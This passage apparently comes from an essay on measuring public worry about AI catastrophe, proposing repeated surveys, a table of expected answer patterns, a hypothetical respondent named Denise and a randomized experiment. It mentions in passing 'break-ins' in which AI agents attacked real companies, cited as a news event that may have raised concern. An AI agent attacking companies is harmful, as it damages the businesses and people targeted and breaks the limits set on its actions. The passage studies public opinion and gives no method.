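A better study would question the same people repeatedly. Researchers could ask what year they expect serious harm, how likely they think it is, how near it feels, how much they worry about it, and which national problems they rank highest. The possible causes should produce different patterns in the answers.

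| What raised concern | Expected date of serious harm | Chance of serious harm | Who changes most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short forecast | Earlier | Much the same | People who heard the forecast |
| The break-ins | Possibly earlier | Higher | People who heard about the break-ins |
| Data centres and bills | Much the same | Much the same | People near planned sites |
| Party campaigns | Depends on party | Depends on party | Loyal supporters of each party |

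Suppose Denise, the van driver, said in June that there was a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, most likely in the 2060s. If by October she says 15% but still expects it in the 2060s, the break-ins are a better explanation than Hinton's remark. If she still says 5% but now expects it by 2030, a forecast is the more likely cause. To check what she had actually heard, researchers could include an invented incident in their list of news stories, since some people claim to have heard of every story on a list.

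Even these answers would leave doubt. A break-in can make advanced AI seem closer as well as more dangerous, so Denise might change when she expects it without having heard any forecast. People who follow AI news also already differ from people who don't before they hear about Hugging Face.

An experiment could separate the two causes. Researchers would give half the participants a plain account of the break-ins and the other half an unrelated article of the same length. Within each half, they would tell people, at random, that some experts expect serious harm either within two years or within 30.

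The most interesting result would be that an early date worries only people who have just read about the break-ins. Menon and Zhang's readers may have dismissed a 2026 date because nothing happening in March 2024 made it believable. A two-year forecast may be easier to believe after a summer in which AI agents attacked real companies.
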